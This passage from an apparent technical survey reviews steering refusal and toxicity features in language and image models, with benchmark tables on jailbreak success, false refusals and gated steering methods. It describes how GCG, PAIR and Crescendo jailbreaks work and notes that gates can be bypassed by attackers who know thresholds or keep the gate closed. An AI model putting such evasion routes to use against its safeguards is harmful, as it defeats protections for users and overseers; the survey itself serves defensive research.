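Lower clamp values can be enough against some attacks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) appends a string of tokens to a harmful request, optimised so that the model's reply begins with "Sure". Clamping both features at 6 reduced the success rate of strings optimised on Phi-3 Mini from 53.75% to 3.25%. MMLU fell by 7 points and GSM8K by less than one. The strings were optimised against the unsteered model, so the result does not show resistance to an attacker who optimises strings against the clamped model. The GCG results also do not include refusals of harmless prompts.

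PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request using feedback from earlier attempts, was much harder to stop. Clamping feature 22373 at 6 lowered PAIR's average success rate only from 91.44% to 82.04%. Clamping at 10 lowered it to 41.10%, and clamping at 12 lowered it to 10.01% but severely damaged benchmark performance. A clamp value that works against one attack with little damage to the benchmarks may therefore give little protection against another.

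Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off with a different SAE. A clamp of 2.5 raised refusals of WildGuard's unsafe prompts from 59.81% to 79.97% and of its harmless prompts from 3.07% to 11.85%. MMLU fell from 67.95% to 59.09%, and GSM8K from 78.85% to 60.65%. The paper also gives 60.65% as the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts, probably a copying error, since no whole number of refusals out of 250 prompts gives that percentage.

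### Refusal features on other prompts

O'Brien and colleagues identified feature 22373 from a single refusal about Molotov cocktails and chose it using a sample of WildGuard. The unsteered model already refused 90.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, so results on that dataset reveal little about transfer. Crescendo is a better test. In this attack, another language model starts with innocuous questions and works towards a harmful request over up to ten turns.

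Crescendo's average success rate over five topics fell from 55.92% to 42.74% with the feature clamped at 10, and to 32.58% at 12. Clamping also worked well beyond the feature's source topic. For malware, the success rate fell from 79.78% to 40.40% at 12, but for the gender pay gap it rose slightly at 10 before falling at 12. The system prompt achieved a lower average, 29.36%, and barely reduced benchmark scores.

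In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues amplified refusal features in two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Their candidates were the features active on at least five tokens of one refusal to explain how to hack a computer, and from these they chose the most effective. They added a fixed multiple of the feature's direction to the activation of every token except the first, rather than clamping the feature.

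The features were tested on XSTest, WildGuard and a mixed set of harmful instructions from several collections and ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Each table cell gives the refusal rate before and after steering.

| Model | Test set | Unsafe refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | XSTest | 59.5% → 76.0% | 4.4% → 9.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | WildGuard | 26.3% → 40.1% | 4.3% → 18.3% |
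| Qwen3-1.7B | Mixed | 41.7% → 66.7% | 0.9% → 10.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | XSTest | 68.5% → 95.0% | 3.2% → 51.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | WildGuard | 40.5% → 54.9% | 4.4% → 30.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mixed | 76.0% → 93.0% | 0.8% → 28.5% |

Steering increased refusals of unsafe prompts in all six comparisons, but transfer was weakest on WildGuard. For Qwen3-4B, it cut the share of unsafe prompts that the model did not refuse by 84% on XSTest, 71% on the mixed set and only 24% on WildGuard. WildGuard includes prompts that hide a harmful request inside a role-play or a hypothetical exercise, which may explain the difference. O'Brien and colleagues saw a much larger gain on WildGuard, perhaps partly because they used WildGuard prompts to choose the feature.

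After steering, Qwen3-4B refused more than a quarter of ordinary Alpaca instructions and about half of the XSTest prompts that resemble harmful requests but are harmless. He et al. do not treat this as a failure, since their stated aim was to induce refusal whether or not a request was harmful. Their experiment demonstrates control over refusal but was not designed to test a usable safeguard.

The evidence for transfer has two further weaknesses. The researchers chose the steering strength from results on the same three test sets, so none of them is a held-out target dataset. They also counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of twelve phrases, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", which misclassifies helpful answers that include one of these phrases and counts meaningless text without them as an answer.

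#### The random-feature control

As a control, He et al. also added the direction of a random feature, but this nearly eliminated refusals of unsafe prompts. On the mixed set, they fell from 41.7% without steering to 0.3% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 76.0% to 1.2% for Qwen3-4B.

This result supports the chosen feature having a specific effect, since a random one did not cause refusals. But it also shows that pushing in an arbitrary direction can do serious damage. Phrase matching cannot show whether the random feature made the models comply with harmful requests or made their text too broken to contain a refusal phrase.

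Stronger steering with the chosen feature eventually had a similar effect. Refusals of unsafe prompts peaked at multiples between about 0.3 and 0.5, then fell to nearly zero. A developer who raises the strength to catch more harmful prompts could therefore get fewer refusals. Steering may also have already been harming general ability at the chosen strength, but the case study measures only refusals.

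### False refusals with a dense direction

Refusal can come from a dense direction instead of an SAE feature. Earlier evidence on how well such directions transfer is mixed. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found that steering vectors derived from some classes of jailbreak prompt also work on others. Other studies have found steering vectors that fail on new prompts or behaviours.

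*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, May 2026) includes a useful test of false refusals. The paper's main method fine-tunes a model so that a disguised harmful request produces the same activations as a plain one. For the steering test, the researchers averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations at the tokens just before the reply, then added the resulting direction to the original model's later layers.

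The table shows how often the original model refused jailbreaks and benign prompts with the direction added.

| Model | Strength | Jailbreaks refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 61.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 100.0% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 99.0% | 56.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 10 | 72.4% | 35.7% |
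| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 10 | 33.7% | 5.1% |

Qwen3-8B gave the most encouraging result in these experiments. At a strength of 5, it refused most jailbreaks and no benign prompts (95% confidence interval for false refusals, 0% to 3.8%). False refusals rose quickly when the strength was raised enough to stop every jailbreak. The smaller Qwen3 model refused more than half of benign prompts at the strength where it refused nearly all jailbreaks.

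These rates are not directly comparable with those for SAE features because the models, prompts and judges all differ. Shah and colleagues identified refusals by looking for refusal phrases at the start of a reply. If their benign prompts resemble the Alpaca instructions they used in training, their test is also easier than XSTest. Phi-4-reasoning gave empty replies to a moderate share of benign prompts, which makes its false-refusal rate less certain. Empty replies would also be a failure for users.

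The strengths do not transfer between models. Gemma refused only a third of jailbreaks at a strength of 10, which stopped all of them on Qwen3-8B. A strength of 400 made GPT-OSS-20B refuse 53.2% of jailbreaks, but its replies to benign prompts were too degraded for the researchers to report a false-refusal rate.

### Detecting harmful text in other languages

Suppressing toxic text in several languages requires features that respond to it in all of them. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features exist by reading feature activations, without amplifying or suppressing any features.

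They ran text through Gemma 2 models and extracted features with public SAEs. For each text, they added up each feature's strength over all tokens and recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise. They then trained a logistic regression to classify the texts from these binary values.

On a multilingual toxicity dataset, classifiers worked best when trained and tested in the same language. For English, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, could exceed 0.99. Classifiers trained on English and tested on Spanish, Russian or German scored 15% to 20% lower. Translating the texts into English first did no better. The gap between same-language and English training stayed about the same with different amounts of training data, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain it.

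Using all the SAE features gave the highest peak scores, but the scores varied more, and much of the variation came from transfer from German to Chinese. Using only the few features whose average strength differed most between the classes gave a better average but lower peaks. Suppression normally acts on a small selection of features, so the performance of a classifier with access to thousands may be a poor guide to how well suppression will work.

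The paper's evidence of transfer between models concerns a different task, which was unrelated to harmful text. The researchers trained a classifier on features from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to predict whether the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model would answer factual questions correctly. These features predicted correctness about as well as the larger model's own features did. The researchers did not transfer any feature or direction from one model to the other.

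Even if a classifier reliably detects toxic text in a new language, suppressing the features it uses may not make the output less toxic. The classifier can rely on features that merely accompany toxic text, such as those for a topic or an informal style. The model may also be able to produce the same words through computations that don't involve the selected features.

Research on steering supports this caution. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2024 Anthropic study which found that the contexts in which a feature activates do not reliably predict the effects of steering it. Gallifant and colleagues also distinguish classification from steering, and cite *AxBench* (2025), which reports that simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering. The cross-lingual result can help developers choose candidate features, but they would still have to suppress those features and measure the toxicity of the generated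 text in each language.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing how every candidate feature affects refusals and general ability takes a lot of computation. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict from easily computed statistics which features would cause side effects. The experiments add one feature at a time, and the features have no particular link to safety, so they concern steering in general more than suppression.

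Duan sampled 300 features from each of four models and added each feature's direction, with a strength of 1, at the last token of passages from Wikipedia. The first measure of side effects is stability, or how consistently the feature changes the model's logits, the scores that it converts into next-token probabilities. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in context $i$ and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change over $n$ contexts, then

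$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\big(\Delta\ell_i,\overline{\Delta\ell}\big)\right|$$

A score near 1 means the feature moves the output along nearly the same axis in every context. A variant omits the absolute value, so changes in opposite directions lower the score. The second measure, collateral, counts how many features in a later layer change by more than 0.05. Dividing this count by the size of the change in the logits prevents a weak feature from appearing to have few side effects just because it has little effect overall.

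The predictors include how closely a feature's direction resembles others in the dictionary, how often it is active together with other features, and how strongly its direction acts on the logits. There is a simple reason to expect them to work. For a small intervention of strength $\alpha$, the change in a later feature $j$ is approximately

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\,\nabla\phi_j(x)^{\top}d_i$$

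where $\phi_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ as a function of the activation $x$. The gradient is the direction to which feature $j$ is most sensitive. If $d_i$ overlaps with many such directions, adding it will disturb many later features.

Duan fitted a ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large coefficients, and tested it on features left out of the fit. The correlations in the table compare predicted and measured rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They use the raw collateral count and the stability score without the absolute value. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which Duan took features predicted to be clean or messy, steered them on new passages, and measured $S$ and collateral per unit of effect.

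| Model | Correlation, stability | Correlation, collateral | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.554 | 0.556 | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.486 / 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.590 | 0.613 | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.396 | 0.381 | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.447 | 0.631 | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

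In all four models, these predictions are more accurate than ones based on how often a feature is active or how strong it usually is. But with correlations of 0.4 to 0.6, they rank many features wrongly, so a developer can use them to shorten a list of candidates but still has to test those that remain.

Screening improved both measures only in GPT-2 small, where it used just the geometry of the features' directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced collateral by about a quarter but made no significant difference to stability. The results were weakest in Gemma, where the predictors had almost no correlation with $S$ (0.028) and the small improvement in collateral may partly reflect a difference in effect size between the two groups.

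The low stability scores in the two larger models are a concern for transfer. Even the supposedly clean features scored only about 0.2, so adding the same feature changed the output along quite different axes in different contexts. Duan tested these models at one strength on general text, and a feature chosen for refusal might behave more consistently. Still, an interpretable label is not enough reason to expect a feature to have the same effect on every prompt.

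Crowding (close resemblance to other directions in the dictionary) best predicted collateral in GPT-2 small, while direct influence on the logits best predicted it in Pythia and Llama. When Duan replaced Llama's SAEs with ones four times as large, the predictors still beat the baselines, but screening now improved stability and no longer reduced collateral. A developer who retrains or replaces an SAE would therefore need to refit and recheck the predictor, even if the language model stays the same.

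## How a gate works, and gates in language models

Amplifying a refusal feature makes a language model refuse harmless requests partly because the intervention applies to every prompt. A gate tests each input and applies the intervention only when the test suggests that the input is unsafe. Harmless requests are then affected only when the gate opens by mistake, so a developer can use a stronger intervention. However, the intervention does not protect against unsafe requests that the gate misses.

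### The parts of a gate

Suppose an intervention turns an activation $x$ into $T(x)$. A gate $g(x)$, with a value between 0 and 1, mixes the two:

$$x' = \big(1-g(x)\big)\,x + g(x)\,T(x)$$

At 0 the activation stays as it was, and at 1 the intervention applies in full.

Every gate uses a signal, which can be the similarity between an activation and a stored direction, the output of a small classifier trained on activations (a probe), or the number of tokens on which certain SAE features are active. A threshold sets how strong the signal must be before the gate turns on suppression. Raising the threshold leaves more harmless inputs unaffected but also lets more unsafe ones through.

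Designers must also choose where in the model and the text a gate runs. Some gates check the whole prompt once, at one layer, and stay open or closed for the entire reply. Others run again at every token, so they can react when a reply turns harmful halfway through. *GAPS* (2026) adds gates on the individual numbers in an activation. One gate excludes numbers that never distinguish the unwanted behaviour from the wanted one, and another checks whether the current value of each remaining number is more typical of the unwanted behaviour.

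A gate can switch the intervention on and off or scale it continuously. SAeUron switches its intervention on or off for each image patch by comparing a feature's activation with its general mean, and AEGIS scales its intervention on each attention head.

### The arithmetic of a gate

Let $t$ be the share of unsafe inputs on which a switching gate opens, and $f$ the share of harmless inputs on which it opens. If $R_0$ is the unsafe rate without the intervention and $R_1$ the rate with it, the gated system has an unsafe rate $R$ and a harm to harmless inputs $H$ of

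$$R = (1-t)\,R_0 + t\,R_1, \qquad H = f\,H_1$$

where $H_1$ is the harm that the ungated intervention does to harmless inputs. Suppose an intervention reduces unsafe output from 34% to 7% and damages 40% of harmless requests. With a gate that opens on 90% of unsafe inputs and 5% of harmless ones, the unsafe rate is 0.1 × 34% + 0.9 × 7%, or 9.7%, and the damage falls to 0.05 × 40%, or 2%.

The first formula also shows which part to improve. In this example, even a perfect intervention behind the same gate would leave 3.4% of unsafe inputs producing unsafe output, because the gate does not open on a tenth of all unsafe inputs.

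The calculation assumes that missed inputs are no more likely than average to produce unsafe output. If 60% of them did so instead of 34%, the overall rate would be 12.3%. The calculation also assumes that the intervention damages the harmless inputs that open the gate no more than it damages a typical request. It may damage them more, because they are probably the harmless inputs most similar to unsafe ones.

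Unfamiliar data can break both assumptions and also change $t$ and $f$, because the gate itself may transfer poorly. If $t$ falls to 0.5 on a new dataset, the unsafe rate in the example rises to 20.5%, even though the intervention works as well as before. The false-positive rate also depends on the data. Park and colleagues' classifier wrongly flags 3.4% of general harmless terms and 27.0% of safety-adjacent ones, and at those rates the damage in the example would be 1.4% and 10.8%.

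*False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious prompts from a language model's activations. Their accuracy was above 98% on data similar to the training data but dropped by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. The paper attributes the drop to probes learning superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. On a dataset of only malicious prompts, accuracy equals $t$, so a gate that used a probe with near-zero accuracy there would almost never open for those prompts.

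A milder change can do much less damage. The gate in *ALTSTEER* (2026) opened on 93.0% of harmful prompts presented alone and on 89.5% of the same prompts when they followed a harmless question on a related topic and its answer. In the worked example, a 3.5-point drop in $t$ would raise the unsafe rate by about one point. Because both tests used the same harmful prompts, they show that the gate is stable under added context, but not that it transfers to new kinds of request.

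### Conditional activation steering

The model for much of the later work is conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. CAST uses one direction to recognise harmful prompts, the condition vector $c$, and another to cause refusal, the behaviour vector $v$. It changes an activation $h$ to

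$$h' = h + g\,\alpha\,v, \qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(h,\mathrm{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, $\theta$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ the strength. The similarity is the absolute value of the cosine between $h$ and $c$, apart from a squashing function that Lee and colleagues apply to the projection. It therefore measures how closely the activation lines up with the condition vector, but not which way it points along it.

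To find the condition vector, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in the 45 categories of Sorry-Bench and paired each with a harmless Alpaca instruction. They averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens and took the direction along which these averages varied most. They derived the behaviour vector from Alpaca instructions followed by the opening words of a refusal or of a helpful answer. They then used a grid search to choose the layer, the threshold and whether the gate should open above or below that threshold.

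For Hermes 2 Pro, a version of Llama 3 8B, the search chose layer 7 and a similarity below 0.048 as the condition. Useful thresholds were between 0 and 0.1 for that model and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr, so developers have to repeat the search for each model. CAST checks the condition only once, as the model reads the prompt. If the gate opens, CAST adds the refusal vector at every later token.

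The test used 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table gives refusal rates for the untreated model, the model with the refusal vector always on, and the model with the gate. The last two columns give $t$ and $f$, calculated from the formulas above.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Implied $t$ | Implied $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.33% / 98.00% / 83.33% | 1.00% / 91.80% / 2.40% | 81% | 1.5% |
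| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.78% / 100.00% / 90.67% | 0.00% / 96.40% / 2.20% | 83% | 2.3% |
| Danube 3 | 46.22% / 77.11% / 69.78% | 0.60% / 46.00% / 1.80% | 76% | 2.6% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.11% / 93.33% / 86.22% | 5.20% / 89.60% / 6.00% | 82% | 0.9% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.78% / 99.33% / 88.22% | 0.20% / 94.80% / 6.80% | 83% | 7.0% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.78% / 99.11% / 83.33% | 2.40% / 98.60% / 3.00% | 78% | 0.6% |
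| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.67% / 84.44% / 86.67% | 3.00% / 80.60% / 3.20% | – | 0.3% |

The refusal vector made most of these models nearly useless without the gate. Adding the gate brought false refusals almost back to their original level, but gated steering missed roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts on six models. Qwen 1.5 32B refused more harmful prompts with the gate than without it, which is impossible under the simple formula. Steering may have disrupted refusals that this model would have given anyway, and the gate would have left some of those prompts unsteered.

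These are favourable test conditions. Lee and colleagues produced the training prompts by asking another language model for variations on Sorry-Bench prompts. The test set probably consists of the original prompts, since there are exactly nine training prompts for each test prompt. The harmless prompts for both training and testing come from Alpaca, which contains few requests that sound dangerous. Refusal counts are also uncertain, because any reply containing a word such as "harmful", "illegal" or "violence" counted as a refusal, and a compliant answer to a harmful request could easily include such a word.

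Developers should expect a gate to help less with suppression than it does in CAST, which adds refusal instead of suppressing content. Without a gate, CAST's refusal vector made Hermes 2 Pro refuse 91.80% of harmless prompts, so the gate had many false refusals to prevent. Ordinary suppression already has no effect on inputs where the feature is inactive, so a gate has less harm to prevent.

#### Combining and reversing conditions

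Developers can combine several condition vectors so that, for example, the gate opens when a prompt matches either hate speech or legal advice. Each added condition can catch more unsafe prompts but can also add false positives.

A gate can also be reversed, so that the model refuses everything outside one permitted subject. Lee and colleagues trained condition vectors on five subjects and tested the reversed gates on four new ones: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. The restriction still worked, since a reversed gate has to detect only what is allowed. It worked better when the permitted subject was far in meaning from the others, such as hate speech, than when it was close to them, such as legal opinion. Reversing the gate avoids part of the transfer problem, but only for a specialised system such as a health assistant, because a general assistant has no short list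 of permitted subjects.

### A gate built from SAE features

A gate for suppression can use the same features that it suppresses. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, introduced Dynamic SAE Guardrails for unlearning, which means making a model behave as if it had never learned certain material. They select features that are much stronger on the unwanted material than on ordinary text. For an input of $T$ tokens, the signal is the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active:

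$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{a selected feature is active on token } i\big]$$

The threshold is a percentile of this share on harmless text, usually the 95th. At that setting, the gate opens on about 5% of the calibration text, whatever the model or topic. When it opens, the method sets every selected feature to a large negative value on every token. Unlike ordinary suppression, this also changes tokens on which the features were inactive, so a false positive affects the whole input.

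The main test used Gemma 2 2B and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The researchers selected features for hazardous biology using scientific papers and calibrated the gate on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so the features and the gate both had to transfer from prose to multiple-choice questions. The table includes the earlier method by Farrell and colleagues, which suppresses features wherever they are active, and RMU, a fine-tuning method. MT-Bench scores the quality of general conversation.

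| Method | Hazardous biology, accuracy | MMLU accuracy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 100.00% | 100.00% | 7.36 |
| Suppression without a gate (Farrell) | 59.22% | 99.03% | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% | 7.21 |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.64% | 99.34% | 7.78 |

The unmodified model scores 100% because the test includes only questions that it answers correctly in every ordering of the four options. The gated method came close to the 25% expected from guessing, with almost no loss on MMLU. For each method, the researchers reported the setting that removed the most hazardous knowledge while keeping MMLU at 99% or more. The table therefore shows how much more hazardous knowledge a gate can remove for a similar loss of accuracy on harmless questions, not how much the gate reduces that loss.

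A separate comparison tested the same feature selection with and without the gate. Strong suppression without the gate removed the hazardous knowledge but lowered MMLU accuracy, while the gated version kept it above 99%. The new feature selection also helped without the gate, reducing accuracy on hazardous questions by an average of 8% more than Farrell and colleagues' selection did.

However, those harmless questions were easy for the gate because each test left out the subject closest to the knowledge being removed, where false positives are most likely. The biology test used MMLU questions on history, computer science, geography and human ageing, while the companion cybersecurity test had biology questions instead of computer science. In the biology test, accuracy fell to 97.62% on human ageing, the subject nearest to biology, and stayed at 100% on the other three.

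In a second benchmark, MUSE, the material to forget and the material to keep are closely related. In one part, Muhamed and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books while preserving knowledge from a fan encyclopedia about them. The model's score on the books fell from 33.90 to 1.79, and its score on the encyclopedia rose slightly, from 35.28 to 37.10. In the other part, both sets came from BBC news articles. The score on articles to forget fell from 29.51 to 0.44, and the score on articles to keep fell by about one point, from 26.78 to 25.65. These results are better evidence of selectivity than the MMLU results, although here the developer had examples of the closely related harmless text. The method was less effective at preventing word-for-word recitation, which fell by only about 44% in both parts.

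As expected, thresholds above the 95th percentile let more hazardous questions pass without intervention, and thresholds below the 90th worsened performance on general knowledge. In a version without any calibration text, the researchers picked features by their written descriptions and tried fixed thresholds. The best threshold was 60% of tokens for biology and 20% for cybersecurity, so a fixed threshold doesn't carry over between topics.

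Using a share of tokens also has a weakness, because unrelated text dilutes the share. If a 20-token request activates the features on 12 tokens, the share is 60%. Adding 180 tokens that don't activate them lowers it to 6%. A gate that examined shorter stretches of text would be harder to dilute, but it would have more chances to open by mistake.

### Scaling the intervention token by token

A prompt may be only partly harmful, and a gate's signal is often uncertain. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), by Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, therefore sets the strength separately for every token and layer. At each layer, the gate is a logistic regression:

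$$g(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}x + b)$$

The classifier estimates the probability that the activation comes from toxic text, and DSAS uses that probability directly as $g(x)$ in the mixing formula. The researchers trained the classifier on only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. Because individual tokens weren't labelled, they trained it on each sentence's average activation and then applied it to each token separately.

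The experiment tested the gate on TET, a different set of prompts written to elicit toxic replies, and measured side effects on harmless inputs using Wikipedia text and MMLU. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The experiment covers three steering methods. CAA adds a fixed direction, ITI pushes activations across a classifier's boundary, and LinEAS learns a map from toxic to non-toxic activations. Arrows run from the ungated method to the gated one, which had twice the nominal strength.

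| Model and method | Toxic replies | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, unsteered | 25.50% | 13.65 | 60.83% |
| CAA | 12.11% → 11.18% | 14.26 → 13.91 | 59.50% → 60.40% |
| ITI | 12.05% → 7.22% | 15.17 → 14.58 | 57.19% → 59.09% |
| LinEAS | 12.36% → 12.41% | 13.68 → 13.67 | 59.70% → 60.58% |
| Gemma 2 2B, unsteered | 18.53% | 14.81 | 53.08% |
| CAA | 6.18% → 5.26% | 15.07 → 14.69 | 52.26% → 52.24% |
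| ITI | 2.62% → 1.69% | 16.79 → 15.23 | 48.90% → 49.72% |
| LinEAS | 6.50% → 7.78% | 14.78 → 14.69 | 51.98% → 52.70% |

On Qwen, the gate reduced the average drop in MMLU score from 2.0 percentage points to 0.8. On Gemma, it reduced the drop only from 2.0 to 1.5. These improvements are much smaller than CAST's, partly because toxicity steering did only modest damage without the gate.

The gate correctly classified only 76% to 80% of 600 new comments from the same source as its training data. A logistic regression never outputs exactly zero, so every harmless token receives some steering. For example, with a gate value of 0.2 and a doubled strength, CAA adds its direction at 40% of the normal strength.

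Uncertainty affects this gate less abruptly than it affects a switch. When the researchers added heavy noise to the training activations, the gate's values moved towards 0.5, which amounts to ungated steering at half strength. But this result comes from a gate with poor training data. A well-trained gate could still give wrong values close to 0 or 1 on an unfamiliar kind of text.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also refitted CAST to detect toxicity, but its gate reached F1 scores of only 70% to 73%. Distinguishing toxic sentences from others in the same collection is probably harder than distinguishing harmful requests from Alpaca instructions. On Gemma, CAST's gate rarely opened and reduced toxic replies only to 14.07%, while CAA with the DSAS gate reached 3.48% under the same limits on degradation on harmless inputs. On Qwen 2.5 7B, however, CAST reduced toxic replies from 29.39%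 to 11.13% with no loss on MMLU, so a switch can work well when it is accurate.

Some evidence from model activations suggests that scaling the steering with a gate disturbs the model less than constant steering does. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) compared both methods with giving the model the same instruction as a prompt. On three measures, gated steering produced activations closer to those of the prompted model than constant steering did. Closer activations are only indirect evidence of better answers.

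#### Selectivity without a separate gate

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) lists conditional steering as one of several ways to limit over-refusal, along with sharper directions and null-space constraints. *AlphaSteer* (2025) uses a null-space constraint. It learns a map that produces a refusal direction from harmful activations and almost nothing from harmless ones, so the intervention itself is selective. In its examples, the activations of harmless prompts hardly changed.

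This approach still depends on the harmless examples used to fit the map, and it has many more parameters to fit than a gate with one weight per dimension. In the DSAS comparison, which used only 32 examples per group, AlphaSteer left 16.32% of replies toxic on Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 9.79% for gated CAA. That comparison comes from the DSAS paper itself, and such a small sample favours DSAS's simpler gate.

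### Gates on benchmarks not used for tuning

Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, training and tuning every component without using their three safety benchmarks. Their SAE was trained with an extra penalty that pushes each feature to give similar weights to parts of the activation that tend to be active together. They steered Llama 3 8B with about 5,200 of the resulting directions and used two gates.

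The input gate estimates the risk of the whole prompt. The system returns a fixed refusal if the risk is above a high threshold and generates normally if it is below a low one. If the risk is between the two thresholds, a continuation gate checks each token. It turns steering on after several risky tokens in a row and off after several safe ones, so steering doesn't switch on and off too often.

The selective refusal score in the table is the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. The last three columns give scores on the harmless tasks TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions), TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

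| Setting | JailbreakBench | HarmBench | XSTest | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −8.2 | −7.9 | −0.2 | 74.6 | 69.7 | 79.4 |
| Steering, no gate | 61.7 | 62.5 | 58.6 | 62.6 | 59.8 | 65.7 |
| Input gate only | 69.9 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 69.1 | 63.9 | 72.6 |
| Both gates | 78.9 | 74.1 | 77.3 | 70.4 | 65.9 | 74.7 |

Steering without a gate lowered scores on the harmless tasks by an average of 11.9 points. The input gate reduced this loss to 6.0 points, and the second gate reduced it to 4.2. Most of the benefit for harmless questions therefore came from the simpler input gate, although the second gate also raised the safety scores by 6 to 9 points.

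The remaining loss is surprisingly large. If a false positive did no more damage than ungated steering, the gates would have to open on about 36% of these ordinary questions to cause this loss. More likely, some false positives do much more damage, since an immediate refusal loses the whole answer.

Those refusals also complicate the safety comparison. On XSTest, ungated steering refused 13.9% of harmless prompts, so removing every false refusal could have raised its score by at most 13.9 points. The score rose by 18.7 points with gating, so the gated system must also have refused more of the harmful prompts. Part of the improvement probably came from the input gate filtering prompts, as well as limiting when steering applied.

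Llama Guard, an ordinary filter that checks prompts and replies with a separate model, did less damage to harmless answers. It lowered scores on the same three tasks by an average of 2.2 points. But its selective refusal scores were about 5 to 9 points lower, and it was much slower, at 45.1 tokens per second compared with 170.9 for gated steering. A developer who can accept the delay could reasonably prefer the filter.

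With gated steering, Yeon and colleagues measured refusal rates of at least 71% under attacks without access to the steering system, but only 51.9% when the attacker had the steering directions and gate thresholds. An attacker can also target the gate itself, because a prompt that keeps it closed avoids the intervention completely.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), one of the most recent tests, applied gated steering to mistakes by language-model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, rather than to unsafe content. It fixed its success criteria in advance and used 200 new scenarios in each of three runs. On a Qwen model, gated steering eliminated most of the interventions an overseer had to make, while steering along two control directions with the same gate had no effect.

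On a Gemma model, however, a control direction for writing style scored 89%, while the direction for the behaviour scored 63%. The gate opened on the same inputs whichever direction it controlled, with no false positives. The paper concludes that "selectivity lives in the gate" and advises developers to focus on the gate while trying several directions. That advice fits the arithmetic, but a gate with no false positives on one set of agent tasks could still produce many on the wider range of requests sent to a general assistant.

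## Gates in image models

A gate in an image model can test the prompt's vectors before generation starts, the activations during generation, or the finished picture. A later test is based on more evidence about what the picture shows, but it runs after the model has done more of the computation.

Gating has reduced the damage to harmless pictures in some experiments, but less consistently than it has reduced false refusals in language models. Most measurements use COCO captions, which include few safety-adjacent prompts.

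### Three gates on internal activations

In March 2026, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues published Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT), which moves activations from an unsafe region to a safe one. They tested several ways of moving the activations, each with three gates and with none.

The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote 2,300 pairs of prompts, 100 for each of 23 kinds of harm. The two prompts in a pair describe nearly the same scene, such as a spiderweb tattoo on an elbow with and without a swastika in the centre. Close pairs help separate the harm from the subject of the picture. The plan was to keep only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7, but the final count equals the number generated and one published pair scores 0.684, so the filter apparently removed nothing.

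At each steered layer, CAT averages the activations over all tokens or patches to get $\bar z$, and then changes each activation $z_i$ to

$$z_i' = z_i + \alpha\,g(\bar z)\,\big(T(\bar z)-\bar z\big)$$

Here $T$ is a map learned from the pairs, $\alpha$ is the strength, and the gate $g$ is either 0 or 1. Every position receives the same shift. The gate runs again at every steered layer and every generation step, so it can open partway through generation. Chrabąszcz and colleagues steer only the second half of the text and image components, because steering early layers ruined the pictures.

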